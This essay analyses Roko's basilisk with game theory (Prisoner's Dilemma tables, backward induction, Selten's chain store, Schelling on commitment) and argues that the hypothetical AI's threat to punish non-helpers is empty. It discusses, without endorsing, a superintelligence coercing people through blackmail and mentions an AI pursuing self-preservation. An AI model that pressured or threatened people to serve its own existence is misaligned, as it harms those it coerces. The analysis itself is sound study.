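# The Prisoner's Dilemma as a Model for Helping a Future Superintelligence to Avoid Its Punishment

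## The basilisk argument and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment in decision theory. It imagines a future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that punishes people who foresaw it but did not help create it. The threat is supposed to work because people who expect the punishment will help now to escape it later. A user named Roko proposed the idea in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote there about advanced AI and the theory of rational choice. The thought experiment is named after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing the argument would put a person in danger if the argument were sound.

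Part of the reasoning comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players who each choose sensibly end up with a result they both dislike. Some decision theorists think players who understand each other well enough can escape the dilemma, even if they never communicate. Roko thought that if two such players can cooperate without contact, one might also be able to threaten the other without contact, perhaps even from the future.

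### What Roko argued

The post of 23 July 2010 was the second of a pair. According to *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, a site hostile to the forum, Roko had written the day before about the "altruist's burden": people who give nearly everything to a cause pay for it in their private lives, and a partner may threaten to leave them over it. The donors he had in mind gave money to reduce existential risks, such as the risk of human extinction, and in particular to the Singularity Institute, which wanted the first superintelligence to be a benevolent one. The second post proposed ways to lighten the burden. In the course of it Roko raised the possibility that these same donors had something worse to worry about. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

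1. Suppose that the arrival of superintelligence goes well, and the resulting AI is very powerful and cares about human welfare.
2. Such an AI would prevent a great deal of suffering and death. More than 150,000 people die every day, so by the AI's own standards each day by which it arrives sooner is worth an enormous amount, and so is any increase in the chance that it arrives at all.
3. People who live before the AI can affect both of these things, with money or with work. Most of those who understand the stakes still give much less than they could.
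4. Some of them would give more if they expected a punishment for holding back.
5. The AI may therefore follow a rule of punishing everyone who knew about the stakes and did not give all they could.
6. The rule can only influence people who think about it. Those who have followed the argument this far are therefore its likeliest targets.

Almost all of the difficulty is in the fifth step. By the time the AI can punish anyone, the donors have already given or kept their money, and the AI cannot change that. Roko wrote that the AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" and who gave less than their whole disposable income, but this wording does not address the problem. To precommit is to fix one's later behaviour in advance, and it is far from clear how an AI could do that before it exists. Roko's answer came from the work on the Prisoner's Dilemma.

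Retellings of Roko's original argument tend to omit two details. First, he pictured a future of plenty for everyone who had ignored the problem, and a living hell for a large part of those who had worked on it, "say, the least generous half". Second, giving more out of fear might not save a donor from punishment. Her response would show that threats work on her, and Roko thought this would make the AI even more likely to want to punish her. In the simpler and broader later version that became famous, the AI punishes everyone who foresaw it and did not help create it, and people help because they expect this.

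### What the argument was for

Roko was arguing against building the AI, or at least against building it to a particular plan. Yudkowsky had suggested that a superintelligence should aim at humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. He had also proposed a new theory of rational choice, timeless decision theory. Roko concluded that an AI that pursued this goal and reasoned by this theory would torment people who had tried to bring it about. He called this "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian", meaning that an AI concerned only with total welfare would accept the suffering of some donors if that meant it would arrive earlier.

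Rob Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, traces the confusion to a logical error. Roko claimed that if people build this kind of AI, it will punish those who did not help. That claim alone does not imply that anyone should help. One can just as well conclude, as Roko did, that nobody should build the AI. When another user pointed out that threats of torture were more likely to bring the Singularity Institute a mob than donations, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side. He wanted the Institute to replace its plan with one under which the AI could not use "negative incentives" on the people trying to reduce the risks.

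The misreading is still easy to make. Taken as a reason to help, the argument closely resembles Pascal's wager, the argument for believing in God in case hell is real. Beth Singler (2018), in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, studies it as a form of implicit religion. Roko made the misreading more likely by also offering worried donors a personal way out. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, so a person who buys a lottery ticket wins in some branch. Roko suggested that if she has firmly committed to donating the winnings, she has done her part. When asked whether he was really doing this himself, he said "sure". A person can consistently oppose a plan and still insure against it, but doing both made Roko's opposition less clear.

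Most users of the forum rejected the argument at the time. Their main objection was that an AI that already existed would only waste resources by punishing people for past decisions. It is less clear how completely they rejected it. The page on LessWrong cites a long-standing user, Gwern, who reported that only a few members took the basilisk very seriously. But a commenter under Bensinger's post objects that many members found a similar argument plausible, even though they did not accept Roko's version, and cites Yudkowsky's own reaction as evidence.

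Yudkowsky reacted fiercely to Roko's post, calling Roko an idiot, deleting the post within about four hours and banning the topic from the forum for more than five years. He later explained that he had never believed Roko's version but had feared that some variant of it might work. He said he had also wanted to spare other readers the nightmares that one person had reportedly suffered, and had been outraged that Roko would publish an idea Roko himself thought dangerous. The ban made the argument famous and kept people who knew its flaws from explaining them on the forum, where everyone would have looked. Neither the deletion nor the fame is much evidence of whether the reasoning holds up, so judging it requires looking at the Prisoner's Dilemma, the game it borrows from.

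### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the Prisoner's Dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners. In it, the police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each a lighter sentence for testifying against the other. Each must decide without knowing what the other will do. Staying silent counts as "cooperating" with the other prisoner, and testifying counts as "defecting".

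LessWrong's page uses money instead of prison terms, which are awkward to reason about because a smaller number is better. The players here are Ann and Ben. They play once and choose separately, and each cares only about their own winnings. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | $10, $10 | $0, $15 |
| **Ann defects** | $15, $0 | $1, $1 |

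Ann can work out her best choice without knowing what Ben will do. If Ben cooperates, she gets $10 by cooperating and $15 by defecting. If Ben defects, she gets nothing by cooperating and $1 by defecting. Defecting is better in both cases, so it is a **dominant choice** for Ann, meaning one that does better than the alternatives whatever the other player does. Ben faces the same payoffs, so defecting is dominant for him too.

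Defecting is also better for Ann if she is unsure what Ben will do. Let *p* be the probability that Ben cooperates. Ann can expect 10*p* dollars if she cooperates and 15*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 14*p* dollars if she defects. Her expected gain from defecting is therefore 1 + 4*p* dollars, which is never less than a dollar. Evidence about Ben's character would change the size of this gain, but it could not make cooperating the better choice.

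If both players make their dominant choice, they end up in the bottom right cell with $1 each. This cell is the game's only **Nash equilibrium**, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. If both cooperate, either player can gain $5 by switching to defection. If only one cooperates, that player can gain $1 by switching. If both defect, a player who switches alone drops from $1 to nothing.

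Yet both players would rather be in the top left, where they would have $10 each. Ann has no reason to regret her own choice, since cooperating against a defector would have left her with nothing. She and Ben can both regret the combination of their choices, but neither could have reached the top left alone. Talking beforehand would not be enough. Suppose they meet, agree to cooperate and go to separate rooms. Ann now has better grounds for expecting Ben to cooperate, but if he does, she still gets $15 by breaking her word and $10 by keeping it. They would need a binding agreement, such as a contract with a penalty of more than $5 for defecting.

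None of this depends on the particular sums. Game theorists write T (for "temptation") for the payoff from defecting alone, R for the reward of mutual cooperation, P for the payoff from mutual defection, and S for what the "sucker" gets who cooperates alone. Here T is 15, R is 10, P is 1 and S is 0. A game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S for both players. Defecting is dominant because T > R and P > S, and R > P means that both players end up worse off than if they had both cooperated. Without R > P, they would still defect, but mutual cooperation would be no better for them. If T were not greater than R, a player who expected the other to cooperate would gain nothing by defecting.

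The players need not be selfish. Suppose Ann were playing to raise money for malaria nets and Ben to raise money for schools, and each cared only about their own cause. The payoffs could stay the same, and the two altruists would defect against each other. The dilemma depends on how each player ranks the possible outcomes, whatever their motives. So to tell whether Roko's AI could be a player in such a game, one would have to know its payoffs, and its benevolence alone does not settle them.

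### Playing against a copy

The algebra above uses the same *p* for both of Ann's options, which assumes that the chance of Ben cooperating is the same whichever she chooses. This is reasonable for two strangers in separate rooms. **Causal decision theory**, the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects, makes the assumption on principle. Ann's choice has no causal effect on Ben's, so she should treat his as fixed, even if unknown, and defecting then gives her the better result.

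If Ben is replaced with an exact copy of Ann, who faces the same table and reasons in the same way, the copy will decide whatever Ann decides. The two outcomes in which one cooperates and the other defects can no longer occur, so Ann gets $10 if she cooperates and $1 if she defects. Causal decision theory still recommends defecting because Ann's decision does not cause the copy's decision, even though cooperation looks like the obvious choice. LessWrong's page describes causal decision theory as the most popular theory among people who work in the field, but treats this case as one where it fails.

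Yudkowsky designed timeless decision theory to allow cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players can cooperate without a contract or any contact if they both use the theory and know that they both use it. They do not have to be in the same place, or even alive at the same time, because the theory relies on a match between their decisions and requires no signal between them.

Roko's answer to the puzzle in his fifth step is that if a person today could work out how a future AI decides, the AI's decision would in a sense already be present in her reasoning. The AI could take that into account when it chose whether to be the sort of agent that punishes, so its "precommitment" would need no event in the past. The argument is ingenious, but it applies a result about two players who both want to cooperate to a threat, which only one of them wants. Ann and Ben would both sign a binding contract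 if offered one. It is not obvious that a woman who would prefer never to have heard of the AI is in Ben's position, or what the AI's "cooperating" with her would consist of.

People who compare the basilisk argument to the Prisoner's Dilemma do not always have the same players in mind. On the forum's own page, the players are one human and one AI. An answer in the forum thread *Where can I read about the Roko's basilisk drama?* (2022) instead describes a dilemma among humans, in which everyone has a selfish motive to contribute once some people start building the machine, even if they all wish it did not exist. These are different games, and one might be a Prisoner's Dilemma while the other is not. Does either game have payoffs in the order T > R > P > S, and what does the answer imply for someone deciding whether to help?

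## Putting the scenario into a payoff table

Whether Roko's scenario is a Prisoner's Dilemma depends on the payoffs, but he gave no numbers. Suppose that helping lowers the human's payoff by 10, in money and effort, and that being punished lowers it by 100. Her help raises the AI's payoff by 50, perhaps because the AI comes into existence a little sooner. The AI can either keep a **threat policy**, a rule of punishing everyone who knew of it and did not help, or never punish anyone. Keeping the policy lowers the AI's payoff by 1 even if the human helps, because the AI has to find out who helped and stay ready to punish those who did not. If she does not help, punishing her lowers the AI's payoff by another 4. The human's payoff comes first in each cell.

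| | AI keeps the threat policy | AI never punishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Human helps** | −10, 49 | −10, 50 |
| **Human does not help** | −100, −5 | 0, 0 |

The table assumes that the human is certain the AI will exist, and that other people will build it if she does not. If the AI could not exist without her, she could refuse to help, and there would be no AI to punish her. A comment on LessWrong's page *Roko's basilisk* similarly argues that the basilisk cannot exist if humans do not cooperate to create it.

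The table also leaves out the order of the choices. It shows the two players choosing at the same time, as Ann and Ben did, although the human chooses before the AI exists. This doesn't matter if the table is used only to compare payoffs.

### What counts as cooperating

Helping the AI is the obvious way for the human to cooperate. In a 2014 Reddit comment, which LessWrong's page quotes at length, Yudkowsky says that the AI "defects" when it tortures nobody and just lets people believe that it will. This reverses the obvious labelling for the AI, in which leaving people alone counts as cooperation.

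For the AI, cooperating means carrying out the policy that people expected it to have, even though it would be better off not doing so. This sounds perverse, but the ordinary game has a parallel. Suppose Ann could choose what Ben believes about her. She would like him to believe that she will cooperate if and only if he does. He would then cooperate, and she would defect and collect her $15. Similarly, an AI that can influence people through their expectations would ideally have them believe in the threat and help because of it, and then avoid the burden of punishing anyone.

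The kinder labelling, in which never punishing counts as the AI's cooperation, does not produce a prisoner's dilemma. The AI would get 50 from mutual cooperation and only 49 from defecting against a helper. Against someone who does not help, it would get 0 by cooperating and −5 by defecting. It would do better by cooperating in both cases, so it would have no reason to defect. Only Yudkowsky's labels put the AI's payoffs in the order that the dilemma requires.

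### The AI's payoffs fit and the human's do not

With those labels, each player's payoffs can go next to Ann's from the original game:

| | Ann | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (defects alone) | 15 | 50 | −100 |
| R (both cooperate) | 10 | 49 | −10 |
| P (both defect) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| S (cooperates alone) | 0 | −5 | −10 |

The AI's payoffs are in the order a Prisoner's Dilemma requires, 50 > 49 > 0 > −5. Never punishing is its dominant choice, because it leaves the AI 1 better off if the human helps and 5 better off if she does not. But the AI would much rather get 49, when the human helps and the punishment policy is in place, than 0, when both defect. Looking only at its own payoffs, the AI could conclude that it is in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

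The human has no dominant choice. If the AI keeps the threat policy, she loses 10 by helping and 100 by refusing, so she should help. If the AI never punishes, she loses 10 by helping and nothing by refusing, so she should refuse. Ann could work out her best choice without knowing anything about Ben, but the human's depends on what the AI will do.

Her payoffs are also in the wrong order for a Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player does best by defecting against someone who cooperates. For the human this is the worst outcome, because defecting against a "cooperating" AI means refusing to help an AI that then punishes her. Her best outcome is mutual defection, in which she keeps her money and the AI leaves her alone. She prefers it to mutual cooperation by 10.

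Different numbers would not make this a Prisoner's Dilemma. Let *c* be what the human loses by helping and *D* what she loses if punished. If she helps, she gets −*c* whatever the AI does. If she refuses, she gets −*D* from an AI with the threat policy and 0 from one without it. For T to be greater than R, *D* would have to be smaller than *c*. Punishment would then be a smaller loss than helping, so the threat would not persuade her to help. For R to be greater than P, *c* would have to be negative. She would then gain from helping, and the AI would have no need to threaten her.

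Roko imagined a benevolent AI, whose early arrival would also be good for the human, but counting the personal benefit her help brings her does not make the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the benefit is worth less than 10, helping is still a net loss, and her payoffs keep the same order. If it is worth more than 10, she has a good reason to help even an AI that never punishes anyone, so the threat is unnecessary.

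The mismatch matters most for the part of the argument that Roko borrowed from games between copies. On the theories Roko relied on, Ann should cooperate with her copy because their choices are bound to match. If the human and the AI were also bound to either both cooperate or both defect, the human would get −10 from cooperating and 0 from defecting, so by the same reasoning she should refuse.

A weaker match between the players also matters. *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* (2025), a paper by psychologists at the University of Haifa, describes a theory in which each player estimates how likely the other is to make the same choice. Let *m* be the probability of a match. Cooperating is then worth R*m* + S(1 − *m*), and defecting is worth P*m* + T(1 − *m*). Ann should cooperate if 10*m* is greater than *m* + 15(1 − *m*), that is, if *m* is above 0.625. This kind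 of calculation captures the intuition that people should cooperate with those who think like them, although causal decision theory rejects the calculation.

For the human, helping is worth −10 whatever the value of *m*, and refusing is worth −100(1 − *m*), so she should help only if *m* is below 0.9. A close match between the players is the best reason to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but here it is a reason to refuse.

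### A trade and a threat

Players in a Prisoner's Dilemma have something to offer each other. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example in which two charitable funds each have $10,000 to give away. Both value the fight against global warming at 2 units per dollar, and each values clean streets in its own town at 3 units per dollar. We can assume that neither cares about the other town's streets.

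If both funds clean up their own streets, each gets 30,000 units. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000, because each also values what the other gives. If only one gives to the climate, it gets 20,000 and the other gets 50,000. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma: each fund does better by cleaning its own streets whatever the other does, so both do, and each ends up with 10,000 units less than if both had given to the climate. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that both funds would benefit if each gave to the climate on condition that the other did too.

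In a contract of this kind between the human and the AI, she would promise to help, and the AI would promise to keep its policy of punishing people who do not. The AI would sign, since it would get 49 instead of 0. The human would be giving up 10 in exchange for the AI's promise to punish people like her. She would rather make the AI incapable of threatening anyone, if she could, and should be willing to give up as much as 10 to do so if the alternative was to help under threat. By contrast, Ann would never give up anything to stop Ben from being able to cooperate.

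Bruns and Kimmich (2021), in *Archetypal games generate diverse models of power, conflict, and cooperation*, trace the Prisoner's Dilemma back to a simpler game of exchange, in which each player controls only the other's outcome. Their example is a mask that protects only other people, so each person wants the other to wear one. If wearing a mask is also a little unpleasant, the exchange becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each person would like to be protected without wearing one.

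The basilisk scenario has only half of this exchange. The human's help determines almost all of what the AI gets, but if she helps, she gets −10 in both columns, whatever the AI does. The AI's "cooperation" affects her only if she refuses to help, and then it hurts her.

A defender of the argument could reply that helping is still the cooperative outcome because it produces more in total. If the two players' payoffs can be added at all, they sum to 39 or 40 when the human helps and to 0 when she refuses and the AI leaves her alone. Roko's own remark about utilitarianism suggests this reply. But the total can rise while one player loses, as it does when a thief gets more use out of money than its owner did. The higher total does show that a trade is possible. The human would lose 10 by helping and the AI would gain 50, so any payment between those amounts would leave both better off, but the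 threat is a way for the AI to get the help without paying.

Yudkowsky made a similar distinction in his angry reply to Roko. He thought one should ignore attempts at blackmail but accept "acausal" trades, which are bargains between parties who cannot affect each other, when they benefit both sides. In the later comment he added that even two players who both want to cooperate need to know a great deal about each other before they can do so under his theory. The two charitable funds would have good reason to acquire that knowledge, whereas a human who went to great trouble to acquire it about the AI would be giving the AI a reason to carry out its threat.

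### Where threats sit among two-by-two games

Game theorists classify games like the one in the running example some way from the Prisoner's Dilemma. In 1966 Rapoport and Guyer sorted two-by-two games by what sensible players would do in them and by whether a dissatisfied player could do anything to change the result. Their scheme covered the 78 games in which no player is indifferent between any two outcomes. The running example is not among them, because the human gets −10 in two cells. *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* extends the scheme to all 726 games that differ in how the players rank the outcomes, with ties allowed.

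The paper's method is easy to apply to the basilisk, which the paper does not discuss. If only one player has a dominant choice, that player makes it and the other responds as well as possible. Here the AI never punishes and the human does not help, so both get 0. This is also the game's only Nash equilibrium. The human can get no more than 0, but the AI could have had 50.

The method then checks whether the dissatisfied player can get the satisfied one to change her choice. If the AI threatens to adopt the threat policy, the human would rather lose 10 by helping than end up with −100, so the game is "threat vulnerable". If the AI actually adopts the policy, she is again better off helping, so the game is also "force vulnerable". Rapoport and Guyer call a game with both properties "unstable".

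They put the Prisoner's Dilemma in a category of its own. Both players are dissatisfied with the equilibrium, neither can move the other by threats or force, and another outcome would be better for both. The revised scheme loosens the category slightly by letting T equal R for one player. The AI in the running example would have such payoffs if keeping the threat policy made it no worse off when the human helped. But however loose the conditions on the AI's payoffs, no outcome in the table is better for both players than 0 and 0, because none is better for the human.

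Bruns and Kimmich reach a similar classification by combining simple games into more complicated ones. In what they call a threat game, the two players' best outcomes are in the same row or the same column. One player chooses between those outcomes, and the other can threaten to move the game out of that row or column. In the running example, the human's best payoff, 0, and the AI's best payoff, 50, are both in the column where the AI never punishes. The human chooses between them, and the AI can influence that choice only by threatening to switch to the other column.

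However, both classifications assume a kind of contact that the basilisk scenario lacks. The Haifa paper points out that players cannot induce or force each other to do anything in a game they play only once. Rapoport and Guyer later applied these ideas to repeated games, where players can respond to each other. Bruns and Kimmich likewise say that players can make threats when they can communicate or meet repeatedly. The AI has no earlier round in which to announce a coming change of policy and wait for the human's answer.

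In *Is that a threat?*, the philosopher Henry Ian Schiller treats a threat as a move in its own right. Its purpose is to change the conditions under which someone else decides, by putting them in a smaller game in which they are "under threat". In the basilisk scenario, nobody makes this move. The human has to work out for herself what a future AI would threaten if it could speak to her, and then treat that threat as though she had received it. The payoffs are the same as those of a threat, but whether there is a threat at all depends on how she reasons about the AI.

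Published models of the basilisk itself seem to be scarce. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Roko's Basilisk* (2025), a post on a personal blog, uses "cooperate" and "defect" only for the human's options. In its model, the AI comes into existence with some probability, and if it does, it rewards those who cooperated and punishes those who defected. The human should help if that probability multiplied by the sum of the reward and the punishment is greater than the cost of helping. With a punishment of 100, a cost of 10 and no reward, the human should help if the probability is above 10 percent.

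The algebra is correct, but it describes one person's decision under risk, and the AI is not a player. The post explains that an AI in 2040 could identify its targets by searching historical records to see who had supported it. It also suggests that an AI with the goal of preserving itself might develop incentives to reward its supporters. But the model has no payoffs for the AI, so it cannot show whether punishing anyone would be in the AI's interest. The post ends with a different worry, that the AI's helpers would have to be remarkably selfish to ignore the harm it would do to everyone else.

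### Turning the threat into a dilemma

The scenario does become a Prisoner's Dilemma if, instead of a threat policy, the AI has a benefit it can give the human. Giving it adds 20 to her payoff and subtracts 5 from the AI's. The AI's choice of whether to give it does not depend on whether she helped. All the other numbers stay the same.

| | AI gives the benefit | AI gives nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Human helps** | 10, 45 | −10, 50 |
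| **Human does not help** | 20, −5 | 0, 0 |

Now the human's payoffs have the right order, since 20 > 10 > 0 > −10, and so do the AI's, since 50 > 45 > 0 > −5. Whatever the other does, the human is better off by 10 if she doesn't help, and the AI is better off by 5 if it gives nothing. They both end up with 0, although both would have preferred the outcome where she gets 10 and the AI gets 45.

The AI's payoffs are the same as in the threat game, except that mutual cooperation now gives it 45 instead of 49. The two games differ mainly in how the AI's cooperation affects the human, so one cannot tell from the AI's incentives alone whether it is offering a bargain or making a threat.

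The exact numbers don't matter as long as the human gains more from the benefit than she loses by helping, and the AI gains more from her help than it loses by providing the benefit. With a benefit of 8, the human would get −2 from mutual cooperation and would again prefer mutual defection. With a benefit of 20, a close match between the players is again a reason to cooperate, and by the Haifa formula she should help if she thinks the chance that the AI's choice matches hers is above 75 percent.

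It is less clear that Roko's AI would play this game. The AI is tempted to defect only if giving the benefit is a sacrifice. Suppose it values each unit of the human's welfare at half a unit of its own. Giving her 20 then takes 5 from its payoff but adds 10, so it will give her the benefit whether she helps or not. A benevolent AI might therefore fit the Prisoner's Dilemma worse than a selfish one.

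The benefit also gives the human no incentive to help, because she receives it either way. If she is certain the AI will be generous to everyone, she gets 10 by helping and 20 by doing nothing. The AI could influence her with rewards, as the basilisk does with punishment, only by reserving them for helpers.

### Rewarding only those who help

Suppose that the AI gives the benefit only to people who helped, and that this policy does not lower the AI's payoff when nobody helped.

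| | AI rewards helpers | AI gives nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Human helps** | 10, 45 | −10, 50 |
| **Human does not help** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

This is a trust game, in which one player moves first and hopes the other will repay her. If the human helps, the AI can pay her and keep 45, or pay nothing and keep 50. If it cares only about these payoffs, it will pay nothing. The human can foresee this, so she does not help, and both get 0.

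As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players miss an outcome they would have preferred, but the human holds back because she cannot count on the AI to pay, not because she wants to take advantage of it. If she knew that it would pay, she would help and come out 10 ahead, whereas Ann would defect even if she were certain that Ben would cooperate. A binding promise from the AI alone would therefore solve the problem, while Ann and Ben would both have to bind themselves.

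Bruns and Kimmich describe a related but more favorable game, which psychologists have called a "helping hand". One player's decision gives the other a choice, and both can then reach their best outcome. Here, the AI's best outcome is to take the help and give up nothing, so the human cannot count on both of them doing well.

An AI might still keep its side of the deal if it wanted something more from people later. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes a misaligned, acquisitive superintelligence that chooses between trading with humans and stealing from them. It has a reason to limit its theft, because people flee if it steals everything it can, and its future income then falls. It also cannot steal what people have not yet produced. The human in the running example has less to bargain with, because the AI already has her help when it decides whether to keep the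 deal. It loses nothing by cheating her unless other people would notice and still had something it wanted.

A comment on *Roko's basilisk* describes a "grey" AI that both rewards the people who built it and tortures those who imagined it but did not build it. With the numbers used so far, this does not lead back to the original Prisoner's Dilemma, contrary to the comment. Suppose the AI keeps the threat policy and also gives helpers a reward worth 20, which lowers its own payoff by 5. The human gets 10 if she helps and the AI keeps to its policy, so she now prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But if she refuses and the AI keeps to its policy, she gets −100, which is still her worst outcome, whereas in a Prisoner's Dilemma it would be her best. She still has no dominant choice. If she trusts the AI to give the reward, that is enough to make her help without the threat of torture.

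LessWrong's page explains Roko's reasoning with an example that also combines a reward with a threat. Alice lives before Bob, an AI whose program she knows exactly. Bob will do things she likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she has not. The page calls this blackmail, but doesn't specify how much Alice values Bob's favours. If leaving the money costs her 10 and the favours are worth 20 to her, she gains from dealing with him, even though he also threatens her. If they are worth only 5, she pays to avoid something worse, and would have been better off if Bob had made no demands.

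## Why punishing past inaction gains the AI nothing

With the choices put in time order and the same numbers as before, the game between the human and the AI has three steps:

1. The human helps or does not help.
2. The AI comes into existence. It can spend 1 on finding out what she did and getting ready to punish her, or it can leave the matter alone.
3. If the AI has spent the 1 and sees that she did not help, it can punish her, which costs it another 4, or let her go.

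This separates the AI's two losses and adds an outcome missing from the table, in which the AI prepares to punish her but then doesn't.

| Human | AI | Human's payoff | AI's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | Leaves the matter alone | −10 | 50 |
| Helps | Prepares | −10 | 49 |
| Does not help | Leaves the matter alone | 0 | 0 |
| Does not help | Prepares, then lets her go | 0 | −1 |
| Does not help | Prepares and punishes | −100 | −5 |

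### Solving the game backwards

Game theorists solve games like this by **backward induction**, working out the last decision first, then the one before it, and so on back to the start.

The AI decides last, after it has prepared to punish and found that the human did not help. It ends up with −1 if it lets her go and −5 if it punishes her. Punishing her would gain it nothing, because she has already kept her money and the AI has already arrived as late as it did. So it lets her go. At the step before, the AI has no reason to prepare for a punishment it won't carry out, so it avoids losing the 1 as well, whether or not she helped. The human can foresee this. She loses 10 by helping and nothing by refusing, so she refuses, and both get 0.

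The AI's decision does not depend on the 100 she would lose if punished. A punishment a thousand times worse would frighten her more if she believed in it, but it would not give the AI a reason to carry it out, and doing so might well lower the AI's payoff further. Schelling (1956) remarks in *An Essay on Bargaining* that no threat is too large to deter unless its size makes it hard to believe, since a threat that works never has to be carried out.

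The table's only Nash equilibrium already gives both players 0, so backward induction matters more if the AI could find out who helped and stay ready to punish without lowering its own payoff. There would then be a second Nash equilibrium, in which the human helps and the AI has a rule of punishing her if she doesn't. She would lose 90 by switching to refusal, and the AI would gain nothing by dropping the rule, because it gets 50 either way and never has to apply it. This equilibrium holds only because the human never refuses. If she did, punishing her would lower the AI's payoff by 4 and bring it no benefit, so backward induction rules the equilibrium out.

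In 1965, according to Econlib, the economist Reinhard Selten introduced subgame perfection, which excludes such cases. A subgame is whatever remains of a game from some decision onward, and a **subgame-perfect equilibrium** is a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. The AI's rule fails this test in the subgame that begins with a refusal. In the *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 Nobel prize in economics, which Selten shared, Mäler called such threats "empty" because the player who made them would have no interest in carrying them out.

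### The chain store

Selten's own example of an empty threat involves a chain store with branches in 20 towns, each with one potential competitor. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter the market. If a competitor stays out, it gets 1 and the store gets 5. If it enters and the store tolerates it, each gets 2. If it enters and the store starts a price war, each gets 0. The store wants every competitor to expect a price war, but once a competitor has entered, the store gets 0 from fighting and 2 from tolerating it.

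Even with 20 towns, the store can't scare off later competitors by fighting earlier ones. Rasmussen (2006), in *Reputation and Repeated Games*, shows this by working backwards. In the last town nobody is left to scare, so the store gives in, whatever it did before. Everyone knows this, so a price war in the nineteenth town would not deter the last competitor, and the store gives in there too. The same reasoning applies in every earlier town, so all 20 competitors enter and the store ends up with 40. It would also be a Nash equilibrium if the store always fought and nobody ever entered, but not a subgame perfect one.

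Hardly anyone expects a real store to behave like this. Suppose the store plans to fight in the first 17 towns and give in only in the last three. If that keeps the first 17 competitors out, the store makes 91. Even if ten of them enter and suffer a price war before the rest decide to stay out, it still makes 41. Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, called this a "disturbing disagreement" between the theory and how well-informed players would plausibly act.

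Doubts about backward induction in the chain-store game do not help a defender of the basilisk, because they concern the early towns. In the twentieth and last town, the store gives in whether or not those doubts are right, since there is no later competitor to deter. An AI dealing with a single human who has already made her only choice is in the same position as the store in the last town.

### What the fixed past does

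In the 2014 comment that LessWrong reproduces, Yudkowsky calls the AI's lack of a motive the "most blatant obstacle" to the basilisk. He argues that, in causal decision theory, carrying out a threat later cannot physically cause a better outcome earlier, because "the future cannot be the cause of the past".

Taken alone, this argument would rule out all punishment, since all punishment is for something in the past. Fining a driver for blocking a fire exit does not unblock it, but the fine may still be worth imposing because it may deter that driver and others from parking there in the future. The causal argument therefore also needs the premise that the AI wants nothing more from anyone the punishment could influence. The running example includes this premise, since the AI's payoff depends only on the human's help and on its own costs.

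The human's position is different because her choice comes before the punishment and can cause or prevent it. If she follows causal decision theory and is convinced that the AI keeps the threat policy, she has a reason to help, since giving up 10 now saves her from losing 100 later. The AI has no motive to punish her once her choice is in the past, but she still has this reason to help if she believes that it will punish her anyway.

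In this scenario, only the AI needs to follow an unusual decision theory. In LessWrong's example, Alice can read the program of Bob, a later AI. If Bob followed causal decision theory, he would not use resources to reward or punish a choice Alice had already made. Alice would see this in his program and ignore him, whichever decision theory she followed herself.

A person can reject the theories behind the basilisk as a guide to her own choices and still fear an AI that follows them. Her rejection protects her only if she also predicts that a superintelligence would reject them. A *Slate* article that LessWrong quotes was therefore partly wrong to tell readers that the basilisk was no threat to people who did not subscribe to those theories.

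That prediction may be uncertain. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, argued that a player should assign a probability to every later choice before working backwards. A human who saw a one-in-five chance of punishment would expect to lose 20 by refusing, so she would rather help and lose 10. Backward induction leads to refusal because it assumes she is sure of the AI's payoffs and that the AI will act on them.

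### "Precommitted" before it exists

Roko's word "precommitted" refers to commitment, the standard remedy for an empty threat in ordinary bargaining. Schelling distinguishes a warning, such as telling a neighbour that one will fight if attacked, from a threat to do something one would have no reason to do. The person making such a threat has no incentive to carry it out, before or after the event, but does have an incentive to bind himself to it, because the certainty that he will carry it out may make doing so unnecessary.

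Schelling borrows a legal phrase, the "last clear chance", to explain how this works. A driver who approaches a crossing too fast to stop leaves the other driver with the last chance to avoid a crash. She gives way if she sees, before she decides, that he is already unable to stop.

The AI in Roko's scenario can neither bind itself to punish nor show the human that it has done so, because it does not exist when she decides. By the time it exists, her decision is over, and the AI has the last clear chance to avoid the punishment. Schelling says that the best defence against a threat is to act before anyone makes it, since there is then neither an incentive nor a commitment to retaliate. Anyone who lives before the AI has this defence automatically.

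Suppose the AI takes a risk by binding itself to the threat policy before it learns what she did. Let *p* be the probability that she helped. An AI that binds itself can expect 49*p* − 5(1 − *p*), and one that does not can expect 50*p*. Binding itself therefore leaves the AI worse off by 5 − 4*p*, which is at least 1 for any value of *p*. Its ignorance makes no difference as long as *p* is the same whether or not it binds itself. The commitment could benefit the AI only if it may treat *p* as depending on its own choice, as the logical decision theories allow in some cases.

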